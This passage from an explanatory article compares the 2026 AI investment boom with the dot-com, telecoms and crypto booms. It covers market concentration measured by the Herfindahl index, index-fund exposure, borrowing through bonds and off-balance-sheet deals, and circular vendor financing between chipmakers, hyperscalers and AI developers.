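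This differs from the telecoms boom and makes a sudden discovery of empty data centres unlikely in the near term. But full data centres don't show that customers are paying enough. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, according to Landymore, so its investors were paying part of the cost of its services. If its prices had to cover all its costs, customers would presumably buy less, and OpenAI would rent fewer chips. Suppliers also finance some of their own customers, "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge", according to the ECB.

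OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and its customers hadn't raised their spending as much as it hoped. But Forlini reported that Anthropic had done well with businesses and that Google's latest model was gaining users. If customers were only switching between developers, total demand could still be growing quickly, and the same data centres would serve them. Anthropic's next quarterly results should help show whether total demand is still growing, because a slowdown at both companies would be hard to blame on one disappointing model.

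More efficient AI could raise or lower demand for computing. Meta told investors in October that its Muse AI system took a lot of computing to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If Meta succeeds, people will have to use Muse about ten times as much to keep the same equipment busy. Optimists expect that increase because cheaper AI would be worth using for many more tasks. There was no such surge in use on the Swiss link that Odlyzko studied. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic grew a little faster for a short time and then went back to roughly doubling every year.

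## How concentrated was the capital?

A few companies took a far larger share of the money in the AI investment wave than any company did in the dot-com boom. Five deals accounted for 73% of the venture capital that US companies raised in the first quarter of 2026. In 2000, the biggest year of dot-com funding, venture funds made about 8,000 investments in US companies. The two booms differ much less in how concentrated capital was in the sector as a whole, and technology shares had a larger weight in the main US share index in 2000 than AI shares have had since. In the crypto boom, bitcoin ownership was unusually concentrated, with about 10,000 investors holding more than a quarter of all bitcoins.

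Concentration can mean that a few companies dominate a share index, that one sector gets most of the venture capital, that a few companies get most of their sector's funding, or that a few people own most of an asset. One of these can be high while another is low. If 500 AI start-ups each raised $1 billion and nobody else raised anything, the sector would have all of the money, but each company would have only 0.2% of it.

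### The Herfindahl index

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the ten largest companies, but it ignores how unequal those ten are. Economists therefore often use the Herfindahl index, which squares every company's share and adds up the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If ten firms each have a tenth of a market, *H* is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one firm has half the market and nine others split the rest equally, *H* is 0.5² + 9 × 0.056², or about 0.28. The top ten firms have the whole market in both cases, so their combined share doesn't show the difference. A monopoly has an *H* of 1, and under guidelines from 2023, US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if *H* is above 0.18.

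Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For the market with one dominant firm, that number is 3.6, so it is about as concentrated as a market with three or four equal competitors. Small shares add very little to *H* because they are squared, so the largest few are usually enough to calculate a useful minimum for *H*.

### Weights in the share index

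According to The Next Web, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 36% to 40% of the index by market value in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly 27% at the dot-com peak.

The ten largest companies also had more in common in 2026 than in 2000. In March 2000 the top ten included General Electric, Exxon Mobil, Walmart and Citigroup, none of which depended on the internet for its profits. By 2026 most of the largest companies were designing AI chips, buying them in bulk or both.

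But the technology sector as a whole made up more of the S&P 500 in 2000. In *The AI boom isn't the dot-com bubble*, Roncalli, who works for the fund manager Amundi, put technology companies at more than 44% of the index at the dot-com peak and AI-related companies at about 38% more recently. The dot-com share was spread across nearly 100 companies and the AI share across about 44, so the average AI-related company had about twice the weight. The comparison depends on which companies count as AI-related. Roncalli included data-centre operators and software developers as well as chipmakers.

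Crypto had no index as widely used as the S&P 500, but tokens' shares of total market value can show how concentrated it was. At its peak in November 2021, Bitcoin was worth about $1.3 trillion, or 43% of the value of all tokens, and ether made up about 19%. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl index of 0.22. Thousands of tokens existed, but the market was about as concentrated as one with four or five tokens of equal value.

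### One sector's share of venture capital

AI companies took a record 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to Dominguez's *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (2026). Their worldwide share was lower, at almost two thirds in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which used figures from Crunchbase, a start-up database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the worldwide share at 61% for 2025.

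According to surveys from the time, more than half of US venture capital in 1999 and 2000 went to internet-related companies. Venture funds put about $33 billion into crypto companies in 2021, only about 5% of what they invested worldwide, because most people who wanted to bet on crypto bought tokens instead.

These shares are less precise than they look, since start-ups have a good reason to adopt the popular label. Roncalli recalls that in the late 1990s, a ".com" in a company's name was often enough to lift its share price. A company that sells accounting software with a chatbot attached may count as an AI company in 2026, just as a catalogue retailer with a website could count as an internet company in 1999. Some of the rise in AI's share therefore probably comes from companies describing themselves differently.

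### The largest AI developers

In the first quarter of 2026, US companies raised $267 billion of venture capital, and 73% of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the driverless-taxi company Waymo and the data-software company Databricks, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026). OpenAI alone raised $122 billion. In all of 2000, US venture funds invested a total of about $105 billion, or roughly $200 billion at 2026 prices.

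The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, was at least 0.23 for the quarter, in a market where thousands of companies were trying to raise money. OpenAI's 46% share contributed 0.21, and the other four companies, with 27% between them, added at least 0.02. In 2000 the average US venture investment was about $13 million, and even a $1 billion deal would have been less than 1% of the year's total.

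Crypto funding was somewhere in between. FTX, one of the largest recipients, raised about $1.3 billion in 2021, or 4% of the venture money that went into crypto companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of venture capital worldwide in the first half of 2026, Huxiu reported. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May and OpenAI's $122 billion round made up about 44% of the money US AI companies raised in the first nine months of the year. Without those two rounds, AI would still have received about 73% of US venture capital.

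The dominance of individual companies did depend on very large rounds, and no company raised a comparable sum from venture investors in the third quarter. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion of venture investment worldwide that quarter and found that investors were still putting billions into a small number of AI deals, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). But there were now 27 deals of $1 billion or more, which together made up about a third of the total. The largest that Huxiu lists were $5 billion each, for Databricks and the AI developer Safe Superintelligence, or about 3% of the total apiece. The Herfindahl index therefore probably dropped below 0.02.

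Smaller companies had a harder year than the record total suggests. The number of venture deals worldwide fell 23% in the first nine months, Dominguez reported. Deals of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture money in the first half, according to Dina (2026). Investors valued AI companies at about twice as much as other start-ups at the first large funding round, and at 6.6 times as much from the fourth round on.

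### Who owned the bitcoins?

The public ledger shows how many bitcoins each address holds, but a list of the richest addresses is a poor guide to the richest people, because an exchange may keep a million customers' coins at a few addresses and one early investor may have thousands of addresses. Makarov and Schoar combined public and private records of who controlled which addresses, and used programs to group addresses that seemed to have a common owner. This let them separate individuals from exchanges and other intermediaries.

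Fortune (2021) reported that at the end of 2020, intermediaries held about 5.5 million bitcoins and individuals held about 8.5 million. The 1,000 largest individual holders had about 3 million, roughly 35% of what individuals held and 16% of all bitcoins in existence at the time. According to Makarov and Schoar, the 10,000 largest investors had about 5 million.

Makarov and Schoar thought these figures were probably too low, because they could not rule out that one person controlled several of the largest holdings. For example, the early bitcoins attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto sit at about 20,000 addresses, and they counted each address as a different person. Estimates of Nakamoto's holdings are often around 1 million coins, so counting those addresses as one person could raise the holdings of the top 1,000 by about a third.

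Concentrated ownership can affect the price directly. If most large holders do not intend to sell, the price depends on the few coins being traded, and a modest amount of new money can raise it substantially. The same holders can push it down if they later decide to sell.

Using more recent data, *Crypto-Microeconomics* (2026) found that exchanges and custodians, which store coins for their customers, held most of the bitcoins in a sample of addresses with known types of owner. Within each type, a few owners held nearly everything. The sample probably overstates the share held by exchanges and custodians, because researchers can identify an exchange much more easily than a private person. The coins a custodian holds also belong to its customers, at least while it is solvent. In November 2022, customers of the exchange FTX could not withdraw theirs.

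Mining was even more concentrated than ownership. Makarov and Schoar found that the top 10% of miners controlled 90% of mining capacity, and according to Makarov's slides on the study, 50 miners often controlled half. This concentration affects security as well as profits, because a group with more than half of the capacity could reverse its own recent payments and spend the same coins twice.

Other studies measure mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. According to *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), the five largest pools mined 62.2% of new Bitcoin blocks (batches of transactions) in the year to February 2020, and 76.9% for Ethereum, which also relied on mining at the time. These shares may overstate concentration, because a pool's manager doesn't own its members' machines and members can leave if the manager misbehaves. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*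 (2018) discusses this objection and cites an earlier estimate that eleven large organisations controlled most of the world's Bitcoin mining power, which suggests that ownership of the machines was concentrated too.

Most of the Herfindahl values in this table are minimums, because only the largest shares are public. The 2026 figure for the S&P 500 assumes a top-ten share of 38%.

| Market | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal competitors |
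|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, March 2000 | At least 0.008 | At most 120 |
| S&P 500, first half of 2026 | At least 0.015 | At most 66 |
| Crypto tokens, November 2021 | At least 0.22 | 4 or 5 at most |
| US venture capital, first quarter of 2026 | At least 0.23 | About 4 at most |
| Worldwide venture capital, first half of 2026 | At least 0.09 | At most 11 |
| Worldwide venture capital, third quarter of 2026 | Probably below 0.02 | More than 50 |
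| Bitcoin mining pools, 2019–20 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 9 to 12 |
| Ethereum mining pools, 2019–20 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5 or 6 |

### Index funds and very large IPOs

An index fund buys every company in an index in proportion to its weight, without judging whether each is a good investment. Such funds were a small part of the market in 2000. Savers have since moved to them because they charge less than funds that pick shares, as the ECB notes. If the top ten companies make up 38% of the S&P 500, a $10,000 investment in a fund that tracks the index puts $3,800 into those ten, or $380 each on average, and about $13 on average into each of the other 490.

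This concentration also affects savers outside the United States. A typical fund that tracks the world's developed markets has about 70% of its money in US shares, so roughly a quarter of the money a European saver puts in such a fund goes into the same ten companies. Eurozone funds had also invested heavily in AI, according to Euronews' *ECB warns AI share boom could end in 'abrupt repricing'* (2026), which left European savers exposed to a bust in the US.

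It is less clear whether index funds make the concentration worse. Siciliano (2024), writing for the ECB, thought they might, and might also make share prices move together more. In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (2020), Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng proposed one way index funds could worsen concentration. Suppose a very large company's shares are overpriced and some professional investors are betting against them. New money flowing into index funds raises the price further, so those investors lose money. Some then buy the shares back, which raises the price again. But an index fund that receives no new money does not need to buy more of a share when its price rises, because the share's weight in the fund rises automatically.

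When a very large company goes public and joins an index, the funds that track the index have to buy its shares. Suppose index funds own 20% of the tradable shares of every large company, and a newcomer with $100 billion of tradable shares joins. The funds must buy $20 billion of it, and without new savings they have to sell $20 billion of their other holdings. A lock-up usually prevents founders and employees from selling for some months after an IPO. If the end of the lock-up raises the tradable shares to $1 trillion, the funds may have to buy another $180 billion, whatever the price. People who save through index funds then automatically buy part of what the insiders sell.

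In November 2026, the ECB published a special feature on this subject, Scommegna's *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing*. The bank also warned that a wave of large IPOs could be a sign of late-boom exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Greenwood and colleagues' history of run-ups gives this some support, since recent share sales were more common in the industries that later crashed. But the finding is little evidence about 2026, because they counted how many companies had issued shares, and a few very large IPOs would barely change that count.

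The sums are very large if one counts whole companies but fairly modest if one counts only the shares sold. Quintet's *Mega-IPOs* estimated that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could together add $3 trillion to $4 trillion of market value. Portfolio Adviser's *2026 AI mega-IPOs* put expected sales of new shares at only about 1% of the US market, below the long-term average, and described the end of lock-ups as a greater risk. Anthropic's share sale supports that concern, because the public bought about 6% of the company's fully diluted shares, leaving about 15 times as many in other hands.

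### Is money safer in a few profitable companies?

Concentration is arguably less worrying in 2026 than it was in 2000, because a company that makes more than $100 billion a year can survive several bad years, unlike Pets.com, which could not survive one. Roncalli accepts this argument but still considers concentration the main risk.

The argument also covers only the listed companies. Venture capital was concentrated in developers that were far from reliably profitable. Profits protect a company better than they protect its shareholders. Cisco was profitable at the dot-com peak, but its shares lost more than 85%.

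The Herfindahl index can show how much risk comes from the weights alone. If each company's share price typically moves by *v* a year because of news that affects only that company, those movements together move the whole index by

*v* × √*H*

If each company's share price moves by 40% a year, the resulting movement in the S&P 500 is at least 3.7% for 2000 and 4.9% for 2026. The difference is small because good news at one company often offsets bad news at another. The index normally moves by 15% or more in a year, so a few very large companies add little risk by themselves.

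But the formula assumes that bad news at one company doesn't affect the others, and the large AI companies are one another's customers and suppliers. If all the AI-related shares, which make up 38% of the index, moved together, a 40% move would shift the index by about 15%. In 2000, when technology companies made up 44% of the index, the same move would have shifted it by about 18%. On that assumption, the dot-com market was slightly more exposed, even though investors had spread their money over twice as many companies.

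The evidence suggests that these shares move together in a slump. Roncalli's portfolio of AI-related companies lost close to 50% in 2022, while other shares lost about 12%. Most of that loss came before ChatGPT's release, while interest rates were rising, so disappointment about AI did not cause it. Spreading money across tokens protected crypto investors even less. Bitcoin fell 77% after its 2021 peak, and all the other tokens together lost about 70% of their market value, even though that total includes stablecoins, most of which kept their price.

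Spreading money over hundreds of weak companies therefore offers little protection if they all depend on the same hope. Concentration in a few companies makes it easier for one disappointment to set off a fall. Pets.com was too small for its closure to have much effect on other companies' revenue. On 4 December 2026, reports of slow revenue at OpenAI, which wasn't listed on a stock exchange, helped push down Nvidia's share price and the Nasdaq Composite.

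Even so, more S&P 500 shares were up than down late that day. A disappointment at one AI company had dragged down the index. The ECB warned that the effects of a larger disappointment could spread across countries and types of assets. It thought banks had little direct exposure to AI shares but could still suffer through their links with investment funds and other financial firms.

Most start-ups fail, and venture funds make their money from the few that succeed, so they have good reason to back many. Google raised $25 million from two venture firms in 1999, a tiny part of that year's funding, and few people could have predicted that it would become the most valuable company of the boom. In 2026 there were fewer deals and most of the money went to a handful of companies, so investors had fewer chances of finding the next Google. But $25 million was not enough to train a leading AI model in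 2026, so anyone who wanted to finance one had to put a great deal of money into a single company.

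## Where did the money come from, and how much was borrowed or circular?

Internet start-ups in the 1990s mostly spent shareholders' money, while the telecoms companies that built the networks borrowed heavily, partly from their own suppliers. In the crypto boom, investors borrowed against their tokens to buy more. Hyperscalers paid for the first years of the AI investment wave out of their own profits, but in 2026 they borrowed on a very large scale. They and Nvidia also invested in AI developers that buy their computing power and chips.

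The difference between shares and debt matters most when a company gets into trouble. If a company funded by shares fails, its shareholders lose their money, but the losses mostly stop with them. A company that has borrowed must make payments on fixed dates, and if it can't, the loss passes to a lender that may have debts of its own.

### Shares, bonds and suppliers' loans in the dot-com boom

Venture funds gave most internet start-ups their first money, and public investors supplied more at the IPO. By Ritter's count, US IPOs raised about $65 billion in each of 1999 and 2000. Few internet companies borrowed much, because those without profits had little to offer lenders as security. Amazon was an exception, selling $1.25 billion of convertible bonds in early 1999 and carrying about $2.1 billion of long-term debt by the end of 2000.

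Telecoms networks cost far more than websites. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2001 that telecoms companies had raised about $890 billion in bank loans, $415 billion from bonds and $500 billion from shareholders since 1996. Almost three-quarters of the total was debt. Some of the money paid for takeovers and mobile-phone licences instead of cables. Gary Winnick, who founded the undersea-cable company Global Crossing, "borrowed billions", according to a Roger Lowenstein book quoted in Dollars & Sense's *Recalling Big Banks' Role in Telecom Bust*.

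Debt was a poor way to fund these companies. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) found that changes in technology and regulation had made market forecasts highly uncertain. Uncertainty about growth can make a share worth more, but someone who lends at 10% earns only 10% even if traffic grows a hundredfold, and may lose nearly everything if growth falls short.

When banks and bond buyers hesitated, equipment makers lent money to their customers, a practice called vendor financing. Suppose a new telephone company wants $100 million of switches and has no money. Lucent, the largest US maker of telecoms equipment, lends it $100 million, and the company uses the loan to pay Lucent for the switches. Lucent reports $100 million of revenue and a profit on the sale, but it has received no outside money, only the customer's promise to repay the loan.

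Vendor financing is an old and often sensible practice. Carmakers, for example, lend to car buyers, who repay out of wages that don't depend on the carmaker. But Lucent's borrowers were often start-ups that could repay only if they found customers quickly or raised more money from investors. By September 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Cisco and Lucent's Canadian rival, Nortel, had promised billions more.

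Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices, was one of the riskiest borrowers. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar had also sold junk bonds (high-interest bonds from companies with a substantial risk of default) and seven rounds of preferred stock, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001). Cecelia Ricci, a finance professor, studied its balance sheet for about three hours in 2000 and concluded that it had no chance of survival. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could report the sales before a quarter ended.

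### How tokens became collateral for more tokens

Crypto lenders asked for collateral, usually other tokens, which they could sell if the borrower didn't repay. They rarely asked about the borrower's income. On Ethereum, programs handled this lending automatically.

Suppose a trader owns $100 of ether and a program lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. The trader deposits the ether, borrows $75 in stablecoins and uses them to buy $75 of ether. The trader then deposits that too, borrows another $56.25 and buys again. If the program lends a fraction *ℓ* of the collateral each time, the trader's holdings approach

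own money ÷ (1 − *ℓ*)

With *ℓ* at 0.75, the trader ends up with $400 of ether and $300 of debt. A 10% rise in ether earns the trader $40 on the original $100, and a 25% fall wipes out that $100. The program's total value locked rises by $400, although the trader brought only $100.

In practice the trader would lose control of the collateral long before ether fell 25%. If the program sells once the debt reaches 80% of the collateral's value, it starts selling when the $400 of ether drops to $375, a fall of 6.25%. Ether often moved that much in a day. The sales push the price down a little further, which can bring other borrowers to their limits.

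Traders in this system used stablecoins as money, borrowing them to buy tokens. US regulators counted more than $127 billion of stablecoins in October 2021, almost six times as much as a year earlier. A new stablecoin adds no borrowing if the buyer pays the issuer a dollar for it and the issuer keeps that dollar safe. But Tether, the largest issuer, also lent coins against crypto collateral. Celsius, a company that took customers' tokens and paid interest on them, borrowed about $1 billion from Tether against bitcoins. A higher Bitcoin price could therefore support more new stablecoins, which holders could use to buy more Bitcoin.

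Economists disagree about how much stablecoins pushed up crypto prices. In *Is Bitcoin Really Untethered?* (2020), John Griffin and Amin Shams argued that a single large trader had used Tether's coins to support Bitcoin in 2017, and that about half of Bitcoin's rise came in fewer than 1% of hours, after heavy flows of those coins. In *What Keeps Stablecoins Stable?* (2023), Richard Lyons and Ganesh Viswanath-Natraj found no consistent sign that new stablecoins drove prices, and argued that issuers mostly created coins when traders wanted them. Neither paper settles how much of the 2021 rise came from borrowing. Doubts about Tether's backing did have a basis, since a US regulator found that the company had held enough reserves on only about 28% of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018.

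Celsius and similar companies added more layers of borrowing. Celsius advertised interest of up to 17% a year when US banks paid savers almost nothing. To earn that interest, it lent customers' tokens to trading firms, some of which put up little collateral, and placed others in lending programs. A trading firm could use its loan to buy more tokens and pledge them to another lender. Customers saw a balance in their Celsius accounts, but getting their money back depended on several borrowers repaying their loans.

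Some of the collateral was even weaker because the borrower's own business group had created it. Alameda, a trading firm with the same owner as the exchange FTX, had $14.6 billion of assets in mid-2022, and about 40% of them were FTT, a token that FTX issued. Celsius spent at least $558 million buying its own token, according to Shoba Pillay, the court-appointed examiner in its bankruptcy. Those purchases raised the price Celsius used to value the tokens it still held. But nobody could have sold much of either holding at the quoted price.

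Anchor, a lending program for the stablecoin TerraUSD, paid depositors almost 20% interest. Borrowers weren't paying enough interest to cover that, so Terra's backers topped up Anchor's reserves. When TerraUSD failed in May 2022, losses spread from one crypto company to another, reaching Celsius within weeks and FTX that November.

Bitcoin miners also borrowed, often using their machines as collateral. By mid-2022 they had up to $4 billion of such loans, by one industry estimate. After the machines' prices collapsed, a lender who seized them could recover only a small part of a large loan.

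### From hyperscalers' cash to bonds

Hyperscalers had much more money of their own than telecoms companies or crypto traders. Until 2025 they paid for most of their data centres with cash from their operations. As their spending outgrew this cash, they needed outside investors. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) predicted that AI companies would have to move from cash to debt, with a rapidly growing role for private credit. Private credit means loans that borrowers negotiate privately with investment funds and insurers instead of selling bonds to the public. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) included a forecast that outside investors would supply about half of the money for AI infrastructure over the next five years, mostly as debt.

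On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of bonds that year, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all investment-grade company bonds, which are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe. If chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the sector borrowed more than the British government did.

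The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated a slightly higher share, with hyperscalers issuing 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024 (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). The two institutions probably counted different companies or periods, but both found a very fast change.

Hyperscalers should have little trouble paying the interest on these bonds. At 6%, interest on $305 billion is about $18 billion a year, and the four largest hyperscalers' operations brought in more than $600 billion in the year to September 2026. The bonds are therefore much safer than telecoms bonds were in 2000, provided the companies keep their older businesses profitable and don't borrow on this scale for many more years.

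Bond buyers had nevertheless become more cautious. According to Colliander, hyperscalers were paying more to borrow than other companies with the same credit ratings, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB thought this might mean investors considered the ratings too generous. Hyperscalers had also sold about €40 billion of bonds in euros, and their bonds made up almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run. The ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), told members of the European Parliament on 6 November that euro-area investors had absorbed these bonds smoothly and that the effect on other companies' borrowing was small and temporary. The Bank of England was more worried about the wider economy and thought demand for AI financing might be raising interest rates worldwide.

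Shareholders put in new money too. Colliander reported that ECB staff expected US IPOs to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. IPO proceeds were on course to pass their dot-com peak as a share of the economy. Much of the money went to SpaceX and Anthropic.

### Loans on chips and debts off the balance sheet

Newer companies that rent out AI chips, often called neoclouds, can't borrow as cheaply as Microsoft. CoreWeave, one of the largest, arranged a $2.3 billion loan in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as collateral. In a typical loan of this kind, the neocloud first signs a contract with a customer, then puts the contract and the chips into a subsidiary. Lenders pay for the chips, and the customer's rent goes to the lenders first. If the customer stops paying, the lenders can take the chips.

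This arrangement is stronger than a loan secured by a mining machine, because a customer has promised to pay for years. But if many AI customers cut back at once, lenders would have to sell chips when few buyers wanted them, and chip prices could fall as mining machine prices did. According to Stan, the IMF noted that neoclouds had more debt and lower profits than hyperscalers and could be weak links. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed that until 2032 it would buy any CoreWeave capacity that customers left unused, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. That protected CoreWeave's lenders but left Nvidia more exposed to a fall in demand for its own chips.

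Hyperscalers also used separate companies to borrow for data centres. For its $27 billion Hyperion project, Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, whose funds took 80%. The venture sold bonds to fund the data centre and will rent it to Meta, whose rent will pay the bondholders. Meta also promised to compensate the venture, up to a limit, if Meta stopped renting and the building had lost too much value. The arrangement kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, as Lichtenberg reported.

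The bonds had an A+ rating because investors were relying on Meta's promises. At 6.58%, they paid roughly a percentage point more than Meta's own bonds, so Meta was in effect paying extra to keep the debt off its own books. In return, it can leave the deal after a few years, at a cost, which it could not do with a bond.

*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), written for the ECB, examines such arrangements, including their accounting. Lichtenberg explains that when a hyperscaler promises to rent a data centre, the owner can borrow against the promised rent, but under US rules the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease until it starts using the building. Investors may therefore see a healthy balance sheet for several years after the company has committed the money. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls this "shadow borrowing".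 It adds that banks often lend to the separate companies too, so the banks could also be hurt if those companies can't replace old loans.

Three central banks published estimates of these obligations in November 2026. The estimates measure different things, though they look similar. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) describes what the Bank of England's estimate includes, and Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the companies.

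| Central bank | Estimate | What it includes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | More than $4 trillion, second quarter of 2026 | Off-balance-sheet commitments only | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic |
| US Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Leases that haven't started, contracts that require payment whether or not the buyer uses the product, and guarantees of assets' later value | Seven large technology companies |
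| Bank of England | Slightly more than $4 trillion | Existing debt plus leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX |

A company that pays $10 billion under a purchase contract gets $10 billion of chips or computing in return, so these sums are not losses, and they are not quite debts. The risk is that the company may no longer need what it agreed to buy. Adding up these sums can also count the same business twice, as adding up AI companies' revenues does. For example, Anthropic has promised to buy computing from Amazon, and Amazon may have to promise money to a chipmaker to provide it.

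Lichtenberg compared the hidden commitments to the investment vehicles that Citigroup kept off its books until December 2007, when it took back $49 billion of assets. The accounting is similar, but the comparison is weaker on how quickly the debts could reach a company's balance sheet. Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew within weeks. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, so the bondholders can't demand their money early. Puga and colleagues expected disappointing profits to bring the debts onto balance sheets gradually.

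Private credit funds are less stable than such bonds if their investors want their money back. By spring 2026, Blue Owl, Blackstone and three other large managers had limited withdrawals from some funds, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. These limits prevent forced sales but make it harder to raise money for the next data centre.

### When suppliers pay their customers

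AI companies have revived vendor financing, but the supplier now usually buys shares in its customer instead of lending to it. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Deals like this, in which a supplier or partner funds a customer that commits to buy from it, are called circular financing.

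The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reported in October that they involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. That is about 68 cents of financing for each dollar of promised sales. Stan adds that the firms receiving the money owed about $320 billion of the debt and that a handful of them accounted for most of the financing and promises.

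A simple example shows why share prices can react so strongly. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in a customer, which spends the 10 on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker keeps 70% of its revenue as profit, and investors value it at 30 times earnings. Its market value rises by

purchases × profit margin × price-earnings ratio = 10 × 0.7 × 30 = 210

But the chipmaker has 3 less in cash than before, because it paid out 10, got 10 back and spent 3 on making the chips. It now owns a stake that cost 10. It is 7 better off overall if the stake is worth that much, but 3 worse off if the stake is worthless. The rest of the 210 depends on the customer buying the same amount every year with money from somewhere else. If the chipmaker has to provide another 10 every year, it can report a profit of 7 and lose 3 in cash each time.

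If the customer runs out of money and stops buying, the chipmaker's profit falls by 7, so its market value falls by 210, and it also loses the stake of 10. Investors would probably value the rest of its profit less generously too. If the chipmaker earned 107 in total, at a price-earnings ratio of 30 it was worth 3,210. If profit drops to 100 and the ratio drops to 20, it is worth 2,000, which is 38% less, although profit fell by less than 7%.

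Nvidia's margin and price-earnings ratio were not far from those in the example. Its October 2026 figures were a 56% margin and a market value of 33 times annualised profit. At those levels, an extra 10 of yearly sales would have added about 185 to its market value. At the 17 times profit it reached on 20 November, the same sales would have added about 95.

The telecoms bust is consistent with this arithmetic. From March 2000 to September 2001, an index of telecoms-equipment makers fell 86% and one of long-distance carriers fell 65%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Bad loans were only part of the reason, because customers that had never borrowed from Lucent also stopped ordering.

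Circular deals also concentrate losses. If an AI developer struggled, a hyperscaler that owns part of it and sells it computing would lose expected revenue and stake value together, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". Alphabet and Amazon already report gains as "other income" when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, so a fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce their reported profits even if Anthropic kept paying for computing.

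### Financing real demand or creating it?

Defenders of these deals argue that the customers would buy the chips anyway, and that a supplier's investment secures scarce supply and helps a fast-growing customer pay for what it needs. A chipmaker has to order manufacturing capacity long before it sells a chip, and a data-centre owner needs a customer's commitment before a bank will lend. An AI developer needs to know that it will have enough computing power to serve its customers in two years.

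The argument is plausible because AI developers have revenue that Winstar never had, and suppliers have so far been able to afford the investments. According to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026), the IMF accepted that the core AI companies had been profitable, which eased the pressure on their valuations. It still named an AI correction as one of three prominent threats to markets in October. In April it had described the effect of slower AI investment, including at firms that relied on circular financing, on financial stability as "modest currently".

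One way to distinguish real demand from financed demand is to check how much of a buyer's spending its own revenue covers. Anthropic did well on this test in the first nine months of 2026, when its operations brought in more cash than they used, but OpenAI did much worse. OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was larger than a quarter's revenue at its autumn rate, so its revenue covered less than half of its costs. Its commitments to buy computing equaled more than half of the total in the IMF's list of 14 deals, though that list may not include all the same commitments.

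Independent investors have no chips or computing to sell, so their share of a funding round also helps show how much of the money could be circular. In Anthropic's IPO, independent investors supplied more than three-quarters of the money and technology companies supplied the rest. In OpenAI's $122 billion round earlier in 2026, Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, together almost two-thirds of the total. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy much more computing from Amazon.

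A supplier's accounts can give early warning that it is lending customers the money for their purchases, because it will report profits but collect little cash. Lucent reported a profit of more than $3 billion in its 1999 financial year, while its operations used more cash than they brought in. In Nvidia's last full financial year, its operations brought in roughly $100 billion, not far below its profit of $120 billion. This is good evidence that most of Nvidia's customers were paying, but it can't show where they got the money. Share purchases are also recorded separately from operating cash, so a chipmaker could fund a customer by buying its shares and still report strong operating cash, even if the customer spent every dollar on the chipmaker's products.

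The demand was real if a developer kept buying the same amount of computing after its suppliers stopped investing, or if other customers took over its chips at close to the old price. If orders fell as soon as the money ran out, the suppliers had been paying for their own growth. By early December 2026 neither outcome had been properly tested, because most of the evidence came from a period when chips were scarce and money was plentiful. It would be much easier to tell whether the demand was real if suppliers' published accounts showed how much of their sales went to companies they had funded.

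## How did investor attention move from one sector to the next?

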